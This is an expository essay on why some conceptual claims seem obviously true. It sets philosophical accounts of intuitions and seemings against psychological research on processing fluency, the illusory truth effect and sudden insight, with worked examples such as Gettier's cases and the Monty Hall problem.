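# Why some conceptual claims seem obviously true: psychological explanations and their limits

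## What it means for a claim to seem obviously true

Some claims seem true to people as soon as they understand them. Two examples are that bachelors are unmarried, and that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. These are conceptual claims, which people seem able to recognize as true from the concepts alone, without observation. Philosophers call the state in which such a claim seems true an *intuition* or a *seeming*, and many of them treat it as evidence about knowledge, morality, mathematics and the mind. Psychologists ask what causes this state. Several of the causes they propose, such as how easily a sentence reads or how often a person has met it, have no obvious connection with whether the sentence is true. It is an open question how much these causes explain why conceptual claims seem true.

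Four examples give an idea of the range:

- A bachelor is unmarried.
- A whole is greater than its part.
- A belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.
- A physical duplicate of a person could lack conscious experience.

Nobody disputes the claim about bachelors. Euclid listed the claim about wholes among the common notions of his geometry, though infinite collections pose a problem for it. The claim about luck comes from a three-page paper published in 1963, and philosophers of mind still disagree about the claim about duplicates.

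The word "intuition" also covers judgments that fall outside this topic. An experienced neonatal nurse may sense that an infant has sepsis before working through the evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) excludes such expert hunches. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, offers one way to tell conceptual intuitions from others, which is to ask whether the claim seems necessarily true. It seems to most people that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but not that it *must* fall, since it could conceivably stay where it is or even float upwards. By contrast, it seems that a bachelor must be unmarried.

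### A true belief that falls short of knowledge

Many philosophers before 1963 held some version of the view that a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good justification for believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described two situations that meet all three conditions but do not look like knowledge.

In the better-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know that he does. So his conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. Yet he does not seem to know it, because he is right by accident.

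The interesting thing for present purposes is how that verdict arrives. Readers do not derive it from a definition of knowledge. The definition they had to hand gives the opposite answer, and most philosophers gave up the definition and kept the verdict. (Researchers have since surveyed how widely people outside philosophy share it.)

### Seeming, believing, guessing, recognising

Believing a claim is different from having it seem true, and Bealer gives examples of each without the other. He believes many mathematical theorems because he has seen the proofs, but the theorems seem neither true nor false to him. It also still seems to him that a sentence is true exactly when things are as the sentence states, though he does not believe this of every sentence because he knows the Liar paradox. If the principle held for every sentence, "this sentence is false" would be true if it is false and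 false if it is true.

Beliefs are also easier to change than seemings. Falsely invoking an authority can get a person to believe almost anything for a while. Bealer thinks that seemings, taken together, resist such pressure better, though he grants that others disagree about how much. A seeming can also begin at a definite moment. According to one of de Morgan's laws in logic, for example, denying that A and B are both true is the same as asserting that at least one of them is false. On first reading, this may seem neither true nor false to a person, and a moment later it may seem true even though the evidence hasn't changed.

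A guess, even a correct one, doesn't seem true to the person making it. Bealer imagines a creature that always guesses correctly about theorems far too hard for it to work out, because superior beings plant the guesses by telepathy without its knowledge. Each answer feels to the creature like a mere guess, and Bealer denies that guessing a theorem gives it any reason to believe the theorem. A seeming is therefore more than a tendency to give correct answers.

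Familiarity is also different from seeming true. Nearly everyone has heard the claim that the Earth is flat, yet it seems true to almost nobody, whereas de Morgan's law can seem true to a student on the first day they meet it. Familiarity may still cause a claim to seem true, and there is good experimental evidence that repetition raises people's ratings of truth. But because recognising a sentence and finding it true are separate states, it takes experiments to establish a link between them.

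### Seemings that outlast a proof

The standard comparison is with vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads. A person who has measured both lines and firmly believes they are equal still sees them as unequal.

The illusion is less persistent than philosophers sometimes suggest. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, in *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, cites experiments in which various cues reduced it, in some cases almost to nothing, and some evidence that a grey parrot named Alex lost it after repeated exposure. But it plainly does not vanish as soon as the viewer learns the truth, which is enough to distinguish how things look from what the viewer believes.

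Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, draws a related distinction between how things seem and what a person judges, using the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines between rows of offset tiles look slanted. One person glances at the picture and answers that the lines are not parallel, while another suspects a trick, compares each line with the next from end to end, and answers that they are parallel. The lines look slanted to both people, but only the first judges that they are. Greve argues that the same distinction is needed for thinking about paradoxes, since a person who has decided which of several conflicting claims to reject may still feel its appeal.

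The Monty Hall problem is an example of this in which arithmetic settles the answer. A contestant faces three closed doors. A car is behind one, chosen at random, and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must then open one of the other two doors and reveal a goat. If both hide goats, he tosses a fair coin to choose between them. He opens door 3 and offers the contestant a switch to door 2. To most people it seems that the car is equally likely to be behind either of the two remaining doors, and that switching therefore makes no difference.

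To check this, take each place the car could be and ask how likely the host was to open door 3.

| Car is behind | Chance at the start | Chance the host then opens door 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 (he tosses a coin) | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 (he has no other choice) | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 (he never reveals the car) | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, which is the overall chance that the host opens door 3. Given that he has opened it, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, and the chance for door 2 is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3, so switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning. More simply, a contestant who always switches loses only when the first pick was right, which happens one time in three.

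Many people can follow both arguments, find no fault in either, and still feel that two closed doors ought to mean even odds. The feeling has some basis, because even odds would be correct if the host had no idea where the car was, opened one of the other two doors at random, and happened to reveal a goat. The products for doors 1 and 2 would then both be 1/6. The feeling does not take into account the host's knowledge, and pointing this out does not reliably make the feeling go away.

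### What kind of state a seeming is

Philosophers disagree about what remains in the mind of a person who has accepted the proof but still feels drawn to even odds. The simplest answer is that the person is still inclined to believe the odds are even, but resists the inclination. Ernest Sosa has defended a version of this view, on which someone has an intuition when merely understanding a claim disposes them to believe it. Williamson's view is more deflationary. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers Gettier's case and finds nothing in himself beyond a conscious inclination to believe the verdict. In an earlier paper, *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), he argued that so-called intuitions are applications of people's ordinary capacity for judgement, and that philosophers call them intuitions when they have a certain scepticism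 about that capacity in mind.

Bealer and Michael Huemer hold instead that a seeming is a distinct kind of conscious state, with its own felt character. Related views describe intuition as presenting a truth to the mind. One argument for a distinct state is that people can be disposed to believe a claim when it doesn't currently seem true to them. A person driving in heavy traffic may be disposed to believe many principles on understanding them, but none of them seems true at that moment because the driver is thinking about the road. Huemer gives another argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. People can feel inclined to believe something because they want it to be true, or because they want to fit in with those who believe it. A mother who cannot bear the thought that her son is a criminal may be inclined to think him innocent for that reason alone.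 When a claim does seem true, Huemer thinks the seeming produces the inclination, so the two cannot be identical. Sosa already excludes the mother's case by counting only inclinations that come from understanding alone, but Huemer's point that the seeming produces the inclination still applies to Sosa's view.

Both camps use the Müller-Lyer lines, but the lines do not settle the matter. Williamson replies that a person can resist a disposition and still have it. The visual system may keep inclining a viewer to judge the lines unequal even when the viewer knows they are equal and holds back. Refuting him would require a viewer who has lost every trace of the inclination and still sees one line as longer. His opponent Paul Boghossian thinks this is obviously possible, but Williamson fairly answers that Boghossian offers no evidence for it.

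Boghossian's (2020) *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* is more convincing when it distinguishes between no longer finding a claim plausible all things considered and no longer finding it plausible on its own. A puzzle in quantum mechanics might lead a logician to doubt that "Mary ate the apple and the pear" always entails "Mary ate the apple". She would then reject the inference all things considered, though it may remain as compelling to her as ever when considered on its own. This distinction fits the Monty Hall case rather well, and a defender of either view can accept it.

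Another argument comes from language. It makes sense to say "the lines seem unequal to me, but they are not". However, "I believe the lines are unequal, but they are not" is absurd in the way that G. E. Moore noticed, since it could be true of a person but nobody can sensibly assert it. Farley, in *Seemings and Moore's Paradox*, argues that every proposed reduction of seemings, whether to beliefs, to inclinations or to beliefs about one's evidence, produces this kind of absurdity. The argument looks decisive against the belief view. It seems weaker against the inclination view, because "I am inclined to believe the lines are unequal, but they are not" sounds like something a sensible person might say about an illusion.

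The dispute over whether a seeming is a felt state or an inclination to believe makes little difference to explaining what causes it, since either would need a cause. The dispute matters more to whether a seeming can count as a reason. If a claim's seeming true to someone is just that person's inclination to believe it, then citing the seeming in support of the belief looks like citing the belief in support of itself.

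### Whether a seeming is a reason to believe

Huemer's answer is a principle he calls phenomenal conservatism, which holds that if something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it, so long as there are no defeaters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two sorts of defeater, or ground for doubt. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the appearance is a poor guide, as when a person learns that an apparently red object is under red lights. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is. The calculation in the Monty Hall problem is a rebutting defeater. If a psychological explanation of why a claim seems true is a defeater at all, it must be an undercutting one.

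Critics object that some seemings have dubious origins. In Susanna Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his ordinary expression look angry to her, though she doesn't realize it. By Huemer's principle, how his face looks now gives her justification for thinking he is angry, so her unfounded belief appears to have produced its own support.

Huemer accepts the result. In *Evidence Is Seemings*, a restatement based on his side of a 2024 debate, he compares such a person to someone who writes a false diary entry about petting a black cat, forgets it, and reads the entry ten years later. The reader is rational to believe the entry, even if the original mistake came from an irrational belief. People have to go by the evidence they have, and sometimes that includes misleading evidence they created themselves.

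The reply is persuasive about a diarist who has forgotten how the entry came about. Once the diarist learns this, however, the entry is no longer a good reason to believe in the cat. Someone who learns where an intuition came from may be in the same position.

Herman Cappelen doubts that any of this describes what philosophers do. In *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), he argued that a close reading of the famous thought experiments finds arguments and little evidence that anyone rests a case on how things seem. Gettier's paper gives him some support. Gettier calls it "equally clear" that Smith lacks knowledge, but in the same sentence he gives as his reason that the coins in Smith's pocket make the conclusion true, while Smith based it on a count of the coins in Jones's.

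John Bengson and Michael Devitt answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a writer can argue for a verdict and also treat its seeming true as initial support for it. That seems right about Gettier. His reason will persuade only a reader to whom it already seems that a mismatch of this sort rules out knowledge, and he offers no further argument for that. In any case, Cappelen's doubt is about the evidence philosophers use. Even if he is right, people still find some claims obvious and others not, and that difference needs explaining.

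### Minimal explanations and three questions

Explanations of this difference fall into two broad types. A *minimal explanation* uses only facts about the thinker's psychology or history, not the truth of the claim or any structure in its subject matter. On a *face-value account*, the claim seems true because it is true, or seems true by meaning because it is true by meaning. For "a bachelor is unmarried", a minimal explanation might be that the thinker has heard "bachelor" and "unmarried" together for years. A face-value account would be that the meaning of "bachelor" makes the sentence true and competent speakers grasp this.

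In 1977, Gilbert Harman gave a well-known argument of the minimal type about morality. To explain why a scientist made an observation that supports a physical theory, we have to assume some physical facts. But to explain why someone judges it wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five, we seem to need only facts about that person's moral sensibility. According to the Stanford entry, the same seems to hold for most philosophical intuitions, which would include the one about Smith's coins.

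A minimal explanation does not by itself show that a claim is false. Schooling and memory presumably explain why it seems that two and two make four, which is true. But such an explanation does call into question whether the claim's seeming true is evidence of its truth. To judge this, we need to know which claims the explanation covers, whether the process it describes tends to favor true claims, and what it leaves unexplained.

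One simple account of the Monty Hall error illustrates these questions. It holds that people divide the chances equally among the remaining options, which predicts the answer of one-half. Without some limit on when people apply the rule, the account would also wrongly predict that they give a champion and a beginner even odds at chess. Equal division gives correct answers for dice and for a host who opens a door at random, but wrong ones when somebody's knowledge has influenced which options remain. The contestant cannot tell from the feeling of obviousness which kind of case this is. A habit of dividing equally explains why people first answer one-half, but not why that answer still looks right to someone who has just worked out that it is wrong.

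## Ease of processing and repetition

One simple explanation, supported by decades of experiments, is that a statement can seem true because it was easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*, and it varies with how legible the print is, the wording, the speaker's accent and whether the person has seen or heard the statement before.

According to this explanation, people who read a statement easily feel that ease, usually without paying attention to it. When they then consider whether the statement is true, they treat the feeling as a sign that it is. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that mistakes arise because people are sensitive to the feeling but not to its source. A clear argument, dark ink and having seen the statement before all make reading easier, and the resulting feelings are hard to tell apart. In one experiment he describes, people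 expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were in a hard-to-read font.

What people infer from ease of processing depends on what they are trying to find out. They take the ease of processing a word as a sign that they have seen it before if they are judging whether they have, or as a sign that it stayed on the screen longer if they are judging how long it was shown.

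People also stop relying on a feeling of ease once they trace it to something irrelevant. According to Schwarz, drawing readers' attention to the font removes its influence on their judgments. This poses a problem for explaining conceptual intuitions by ease alone, because in the Monty Hall problem people can know where their error comes from and still feel drawn to even odds. The comparison is only suggestive, though, since the font experiments measured people's judgments, not whether the feeling persisted.

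### Why ease should suggest truth

Schwarz proposes that people judge whether a statement is true by one or more of five criteria, and that ease of processing counts in the statement's favor on each.

| Criterion | The slow way to check | Why ease favors a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do other people believe it? | Consult a survey or ask around | Popular beliefs come up often, so they feel familiar |
| Does it fit what I already know? | Compare it with other knowledge | People slow down when information conflicts with what they know |
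| Is it internally coherent? | Work out how its parts relate | Coherent stories are easier to follow |
| Is there much evidence for it? | Search the literature or one's memory | Where evidence is plentiful, some of it comes to mind quickly |
| Is the source trustworthy? | Look into the source's training and record | People recognize established sources more easily |

Each inference in the right-hand column is usually reasonable, but it goes wrong when the ease has some other cause, which experimenters can create. In an experiment on the popularity criterion, Schwarz and his colleagues played people a recording of a group discussion. Those who heard an opinion once estimated that 57% of people shared it. The estimate was reasonably higher, at 72%, among those who heard it from three different speakers, but it was also higher, at 67%, among those who heard one speaker say it three times.

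Schwarz describes an experiment on how people judge fit with existing knowledge. Participants answered a trick question, which asked for the number of animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark. The biblical figure was Noah, as most people know. Yet when the font was easy to read, 88% of participants missed the error and answered "two", even though the instructions had warned them about faulty questions. When the font was hard to read, only 52% did.

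People who list a few arguments for their own opinion end up more confident in it than people who list many, apparently because a long list is hard to complete. People who only read the lists find the longer ones more convincing. The people writing the arguments also become more confident as they produce more of them if experimenters lead them to blame the difficulty on background music.

### An experiment on legibility

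A simple test of the account is to change only how easy a sentence is to read. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about which country a city is in, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some statements appeared in highly visible colors (blue or red) on a white screen, and others in less visible ones (green, yellow or light blue). Participants judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance and the less visible ones true at chance level.

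The color of the letters is unrelated to where Osorno is, so the result supports a causal claim. A survey could not establish that claim, because the statements people find easy to read in ordinary life may also be better written or more familiar. The effect was small, at roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

Ease of processing can also make people more likely to accept either a claim or its opposite. Schwarz describes an experiment in which some people judged whether the Australian singer Nick Cave "is alive" and others whether he "is dead". Adding the same portrait of him made people more likely to accept whichever statement they had been given. A picture of the person a sentence is about makes the sentence easier to understand, but it is not evidence for or against it. So the process this account describes has no built-in tendency to favor the true statement over its opposite.

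### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

Researchers usually make statements easier to process by repeating them. In the first such experiment, published by Hasher and colleagues in 1977, participants rated their confidence in 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and some were false, such as that the People's Republic of China dates from 1947. Later sessions repeated some of the statements, mixed with new ones. Participants grew more confident in the repeated statements, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

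Later experiments usually have two phases. People first read a set of statements, often while doing something unrelated such as rating how interesting they are, and then judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Good designs rotate the statements so that each is repeated for some participants and new for others. Any average difference in ratings between repeated and new statements must then come from the repetition.

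Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies, with 366 effect sizes from 31,184 participants. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when disappointing results go unpublished. Correcting for this pattern reduced the estimate from 0.57, given in the *Supplementary Information*, to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

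If the scores for repeated and for new statements each follow a bell curve with the same spread, a *g* of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen repeated score has a 60% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen new one. The chance would be 50% if repetition had no effect. The formula is Φ(*g*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below *x*, and *g*/√2 is about 0.26. For a single repeated statement and a single new one, the chance could be closer to 50%, because some studies calculate the spread from each participant's average rating, and averages vary less than single ratings do.

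### When repetition matters more and less

The studies behind this average vary widely in their results. The table gives corrected estimates for the factors that mattered most. These estimates are not adjusted for one another, so they show the pattern better than each factor's exact contribution.

| Condition | *g* | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
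| People first did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| People first only read or listened | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| A cue at first exposure that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No such cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
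| A cue at first exposure that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

The top row matters most for conceptual claims. When people consider whether a statement is true the first time they meet it, repeating it later does little to make it seem truer, and the interval for the effect includes zero. Students normally meet Gettier's case, or the claim that a whole is greater than its part, by being asked whether it is true. Some studies suggest that this protection against repetition fades after about two days.

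Knowledge protects people from this effect less than one might expect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite work showing that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result in its title. Researchers disagree about how knowledge and ease of processing combine. One early model proposed that people consult their knowledge only when something feels wrong, but later experiments support a model in which they consult it first.

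Repetition also seems to have more influence when repeated and new statements appear together. Schwarz attributes this to people noticing changes in ease more than constant ease. In a mixed list, a familiar statement feels easy after an unfamiliar one, but in a list of only familiar statements, none stands out. In a related experiment, people who had studied a list were especially likely to falsely remember seeing pronounceable non-words such as HENSION. Real words were even easier to read but caused fewer such errors, presumably because people aren't surprised when a real word is easy to read.

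The meta-analysis is consistent with this explanation but adds little support. The effect was 0.38 when the same people judged both kinds of statement and 0.17 when separate groups judged each kind. However, only five effect sizes came from separate groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, ease of processing can do less to make a claim seem true when someone considers it by itself, as people often do with conceptual claims.

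### Further repetitions

Until recently, almost every experiment used three repetitions or fewer, which left open whether belief keeps rising with more repetition. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements one, three, five, seven or nine times, asking each time how interesting the statement was. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and an equal number of new ones on a six-point scale. Among the 51 participants analyzed, repeated statements averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76. Another experiment showed statements up to 27 times.

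In both experiments, ratings rose logarithmically with the number of presentations, so each additional presentation raised them by less. On a logarithmic curve, ratings rise as much from zero to one earlier exposure as from one to three, or from three to seven. The largest single gain came when people encountered a statement for the second time.

Repetition can reduce belief when it looks like an attempt to persuade. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which one sentence about microcredit appeared up to seven times in a newspaper interview. Some readers took the repetition as pressure and so believed the sentence less.

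### Opinions, and statements nobody doubts

Unlike the answers to trivia questions, many of the claims that interest philosophers cannot be looked up, which raises the question of whether repetition also affects opinions. For a long time, the evidence that it does was weaker than its reputation. *That's just like, your opinion, man* traces this evidence to a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues that included social and political opinions. Dozens of later articles cited the experiment as showing the effect, although the relevant statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold and nobody had analyzed the opinions separately.

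Ye and colleagues now estimate the effect of repetition at 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, and at 0.31 for statements that nobody could verify, a category that also includes meaningless sentences. Each estimate is based on 12 effect sizes and is therefore imprecise, but both intervals exclude zero, so repetition probably does make opinions seem truer.

Conceptual claims are a harder test of the effect of repetition because many of them do not seem uncertain at all. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) used a simulation and a preregistered experiment to test whether repetition affects belief even in statements that are obviously true or obviously false. They concluded that it raises belief in all statements. An earlier study found no effect for absurdities such as "The earth is a perfect square",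 but people may disbelieve such a sentence so firmly that a small rise in belief still leaves their ratings at the bottom of the scale.

The same must be true at the top of the scale. Someone who gives "a bachelor is unmarried" the highest rating on first reading cannot rate it higher on the second. Repetition may strengthen their belief slightly, but it cannot explain the first rating.

### Whether trusting repetition is reasonable

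Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease of processing is a reliable sign of truth so long as most of the statements a person meets are true, even though the name "illusory truth effect" suggests a mistake. They imagine 100 statements made easy to process by repetition, of which 90 are true. If people accept 60% of them regardless of which are true, they correctly accept 54 truths and correctly reject 4 falsehoods, for a total of 58 right answers. Flipping a coin would average 50.

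This argument supports less than it seems to. Reber and Unkelbach assume, for simplicity, that true and false statements become easy to process at the same rate. On that assumption, an easy statement is as likely to be true as any other statement the person has encountered. Their example therefore gives a reason to trust statements in general, but not to trust a repeated statement more than a new one. Repeated statements would deserve more trust only if true statements were repeated more often than false ones.

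Reber and Unkelbach do offer a reason to expect this. The Pyramid of Cheops has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so unless a particular error spreads, people should hear the correct figure more often than any single wrong one. They also describe an experiment suggesting that people learn to connect ease with truth and can learn the opposite. After training in which the statements in easily read print were all false, participants became less likely to accept a new statement when its print was easy to read, and also less likely to accept a statement when it was repeated.

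A repeated assertion is further evidence when it comes from a second reliable person who judged independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Someone who gets such questions right with probability 0.7 asserts it. They would do so with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so the odds become 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. If a second, equally reliable person independently asserts it too, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 again and become 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.84.

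If each speaker is right with probability only 0.4, each assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4/6. Two assertions lower even odds to 16 to 36, a probability of 0.31, so hearing the claim twice from such speakers is a reason to believe it *less*. If speakers are right exactly half the time, their assertions don't change the probability, no matter how many there are.

In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) model a source that usually tells the truth but sometimes errs. A given true statement is more likely to recur than a given false one, so believing repeated statements more improves accuracy. If the source mostly conveys falsehoods, this advantage should shrink or reverse. They tested whether people respond to repetition roughly as the model predicts.

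In one online experiment, 4,947 people saw 16 news headlines over several rounds and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the headlines were true for one group and four for the other. Both groups saw the same mix of repeated headlines, three true and three false. Everyone then rated the truth of 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief substantially less in the group that had seen mostly false headlines. Most people in that group showed no illusory truth effect, and some believed headlines less when they were repeated.

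So people do adjust to their surroundings, but these participants were not tracking whether repeated headlines were more often true than new ones. In the mostly true condition, half of the repeated headlines in the rating phase were true, compared with three-quarters of the new ones, yet repetition raised belief more in this group. Participants seem to have applied a rule that suits honest sources in general.

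Other evidence is less favorable to the rational account. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, the effect was no smaller when a larger share of the statements was false. This result does not refute Orchinik and colleagues, because the interval around it is wide and participants in many studies could not have told how many of the statements were false. But *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports that the effect also occurred in a setting with a lot of advertising, where readers had some reason for distrust. People appear to be sensitive to the quality of their sources, but not consistently.

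### When repetitions are independent

The calculation with two speakers assumed that they were independent, meaning that, once the truth of the matter is fixed, one speaker's being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong. If the second speaker simply repeats the first, the second assertion adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.70. If the second speaker copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability is about 0.75.

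In ordinary life, most repetitions of a claim are far from independent. Newspapers print the same agency report, and friends pass on the same post. In the laboratory, repetition usually has no value as evidence, because experimenters choose which statements to repeat without regard to their truth. People respond to it anyway, and the recorded discussion described above suggests that they are poor at allowing for copying, since one speaker repeating an opinion had almost as much influence as three speakers who shared it. In eyewitness research, *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...* similarly found that spreading misinformation across several sources did not increase suggestibility beyond the effect of repeating it.

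The same doubt applies to agreement about conceptual claims. Generations of pupils and their teachers learned from Euclid that a whole is greater than its part, so the many textbooks that repeat the principle may reflect very few independent judgments.

### What ease leaves unexplained

Repetition and legibility mostly affect people's judgments of statements they were undecided about, and the effect is modest. They make people more likely to accept that Osorno is in Chile. Nothing in these experiments suggests that clear print makes it seem that Osorno *must* be in Chile, and on Bealer's account this appearance of necessity distinguishes conceptual intuitions.

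Such a claim can also seem necessary on first hearing, and when it is hard to read. One example is "if Zvorthag is taller than Quexil and Quexil is taller than Brunwyth, then Zvorthag is taller than Brunwyth". No reader has met this sentence before, and the names are hard to read, but it still seems bound to be true. "A bachelor is married" seems absurd, although it is short and made of common words. If people judged these sentences by how easily they read, they would find the false one more convincing.

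A defender of the account can reply that ease depends on meaning as well as print. Psychologists distinguish *perceptual* fluency, the ease of making out the words, from *conceptual* fluency, the ease of grasping what they mean and relating it to what one knows. "A bachelor is married" might be easy to read but hard to make sense of. A recent theory described by Ye and colleagues goes further, holding that a statement seems true when the ideas it mentions are coherently linked in memory, and that repetition makes it seem truer by strengthening those links.

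An association between words cannot by itself distinguish "a bachelor is unmarried" from "a bachelor is married", since "bachelor" brings "married" to mind about as readily as "unmarried". The association would also have to record that bachelors are *not* married. A clash of meaning also doesn't always make a sentence feel difficult. For example, people often miss the error when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. If "a bachelor is married" does feel difficult, it is presumably because the reader has understood it and noticed that the two words exclude each other. The difficulty would then result from seeing that the sentence is false, so it could not explain how the reader sees this.

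## Sudden insight as a sign of truth

Some claims, such as de Morgan's law, may not seem true on first reading but then suddenly seem true. Psychologists call the feeling that comes with this change an *aha experience*. It seems more likely than clear print to explain conceptual intuitions, because it brings strong confidence, often before the person has checked the claim.

### What the feeling consists of

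In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) studied what people mean when they report an aha. They showed 70 students short films of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. After every attempt, the students rated the strength of any aha and how sudden, pleasant, certain or surprising the solution had felt. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty were the main components of the aha experience. Nobody told the students whether they were right, and some had aha experiences about wrong solutions, which Danek and Wiley call *false insights*. These had the same three components as true insights but were weaker on average.

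One explanation for the certainty that comes with sudden insight extends the account of processing fluency. In *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience*, Topolinski and Reber (2010) propose that the certainty comes from a sudden gain in ease. When the solution to a difficult problem appears, thinking that was slow becomes effortless. People tend to take ease as a sign of truth, and this ease is hard to miss because it follows difficulty. Ease is also pleasant, which would explain why insights feel good. *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, by Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Topolinski and Reber gave people an anagram or a math problem and then displayed a solution after a shorter or longer wait. People were more inclined to judge the solution true when it appeared sooner, although the length of the wait has no bearing on whether a solution is correct.

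*The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024) provides further support. The researchers gave 160 Russian speakers visual word puzzles similar to "KNOW LEDGE", which stands for a gap in knowledge. People rated each puzzle's difficulty after five seconds and again once they had an answer. The stronger the aha when they solved a puzzle, the more their difficulty rating fell. The link also held, more weakly, when they gave no answer and the researchers showed them the solution. A sudden gain in ease should produce this pattern, though an aha might also make a puzzle seem easy in retrospect.

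Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Insight and the selection of ideas*, suggest that the feeling of certainty helps people choose among ideas. Much of the work on a problem happens outside awareness, so when an idea comes to mind, the person can't review the steps that led to it but still has to decide whether to trust it. On this account, the feeling signals how well the new idea fits what the person already knows. They call acting on this feeling as a quick rule the *Eureka heuristic*.

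The two accounts are compatible, since an idea that fits a person's other beliefs is probably also easy to process. But if the feeling of insight depends on a gain in ease, a shorter wait can produce it, whereas if it depends on fit, it is about as reliable as the beliefs the idea fits. On both accounts, people may attribute the feeling to the wrong thing.

### A scrambled word in a claim about free will

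If people use the feeling of insight to judge ideas, an aha with an irrelevant cause should make an unrelated idea seem truer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, using 15 claims that nobody can prove or refute, such as "It is useless to pursue justice". The anagram group saw each claim with its last word missing and scrambled below, such as "Free will is a powerful ____" with "oinliusl" under it. They had 15 seconds to unscramble the word ("illusion"). They then saw the whole claim and rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). After rating it, they reported whether they had had an aha while working on the anagram. A control group rated the same claims without anagrams.

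The researchers recruited 1,500 Americans and then repeated the experiment with another 1,500.

| Average truth rating | First sample | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no anagrams | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Anagram without an aha | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram with an aha | 7.21 | 7.34 |
| Solved anagram without an aha | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Solved anagram with an aha | 7.28 | 7.29 |

People rated claims higher when they had an aha moment (7.21 versus 6.35 in the first sample, and 7.34 versus 6.52 in the replication). The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Since the middle of the scale is 6.5, the typical difference was between being undecided and leaning slightly towards agreement. The gap is just as large in the last two rows, which compare only anagrams that people solved, so it is not simply due to solving the anagram.

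Laukkonen and colleagues think their results also count against the idea that claims seem true because they are easy to process. Solving the anagram should make a claim easier to process whether or not an aha comes with it. Claims with no anagram should be easiest of all and therefore seem truest, yet they got the lowest ratings. This is a good argument against explanations based on overall ease, but a weaker one against Topolinski and Reber, who appeal to a sudden *gain* in ease. Readers who saw a claim without an anagram had no difficulty to overcome, so they would not have experienced that gain.

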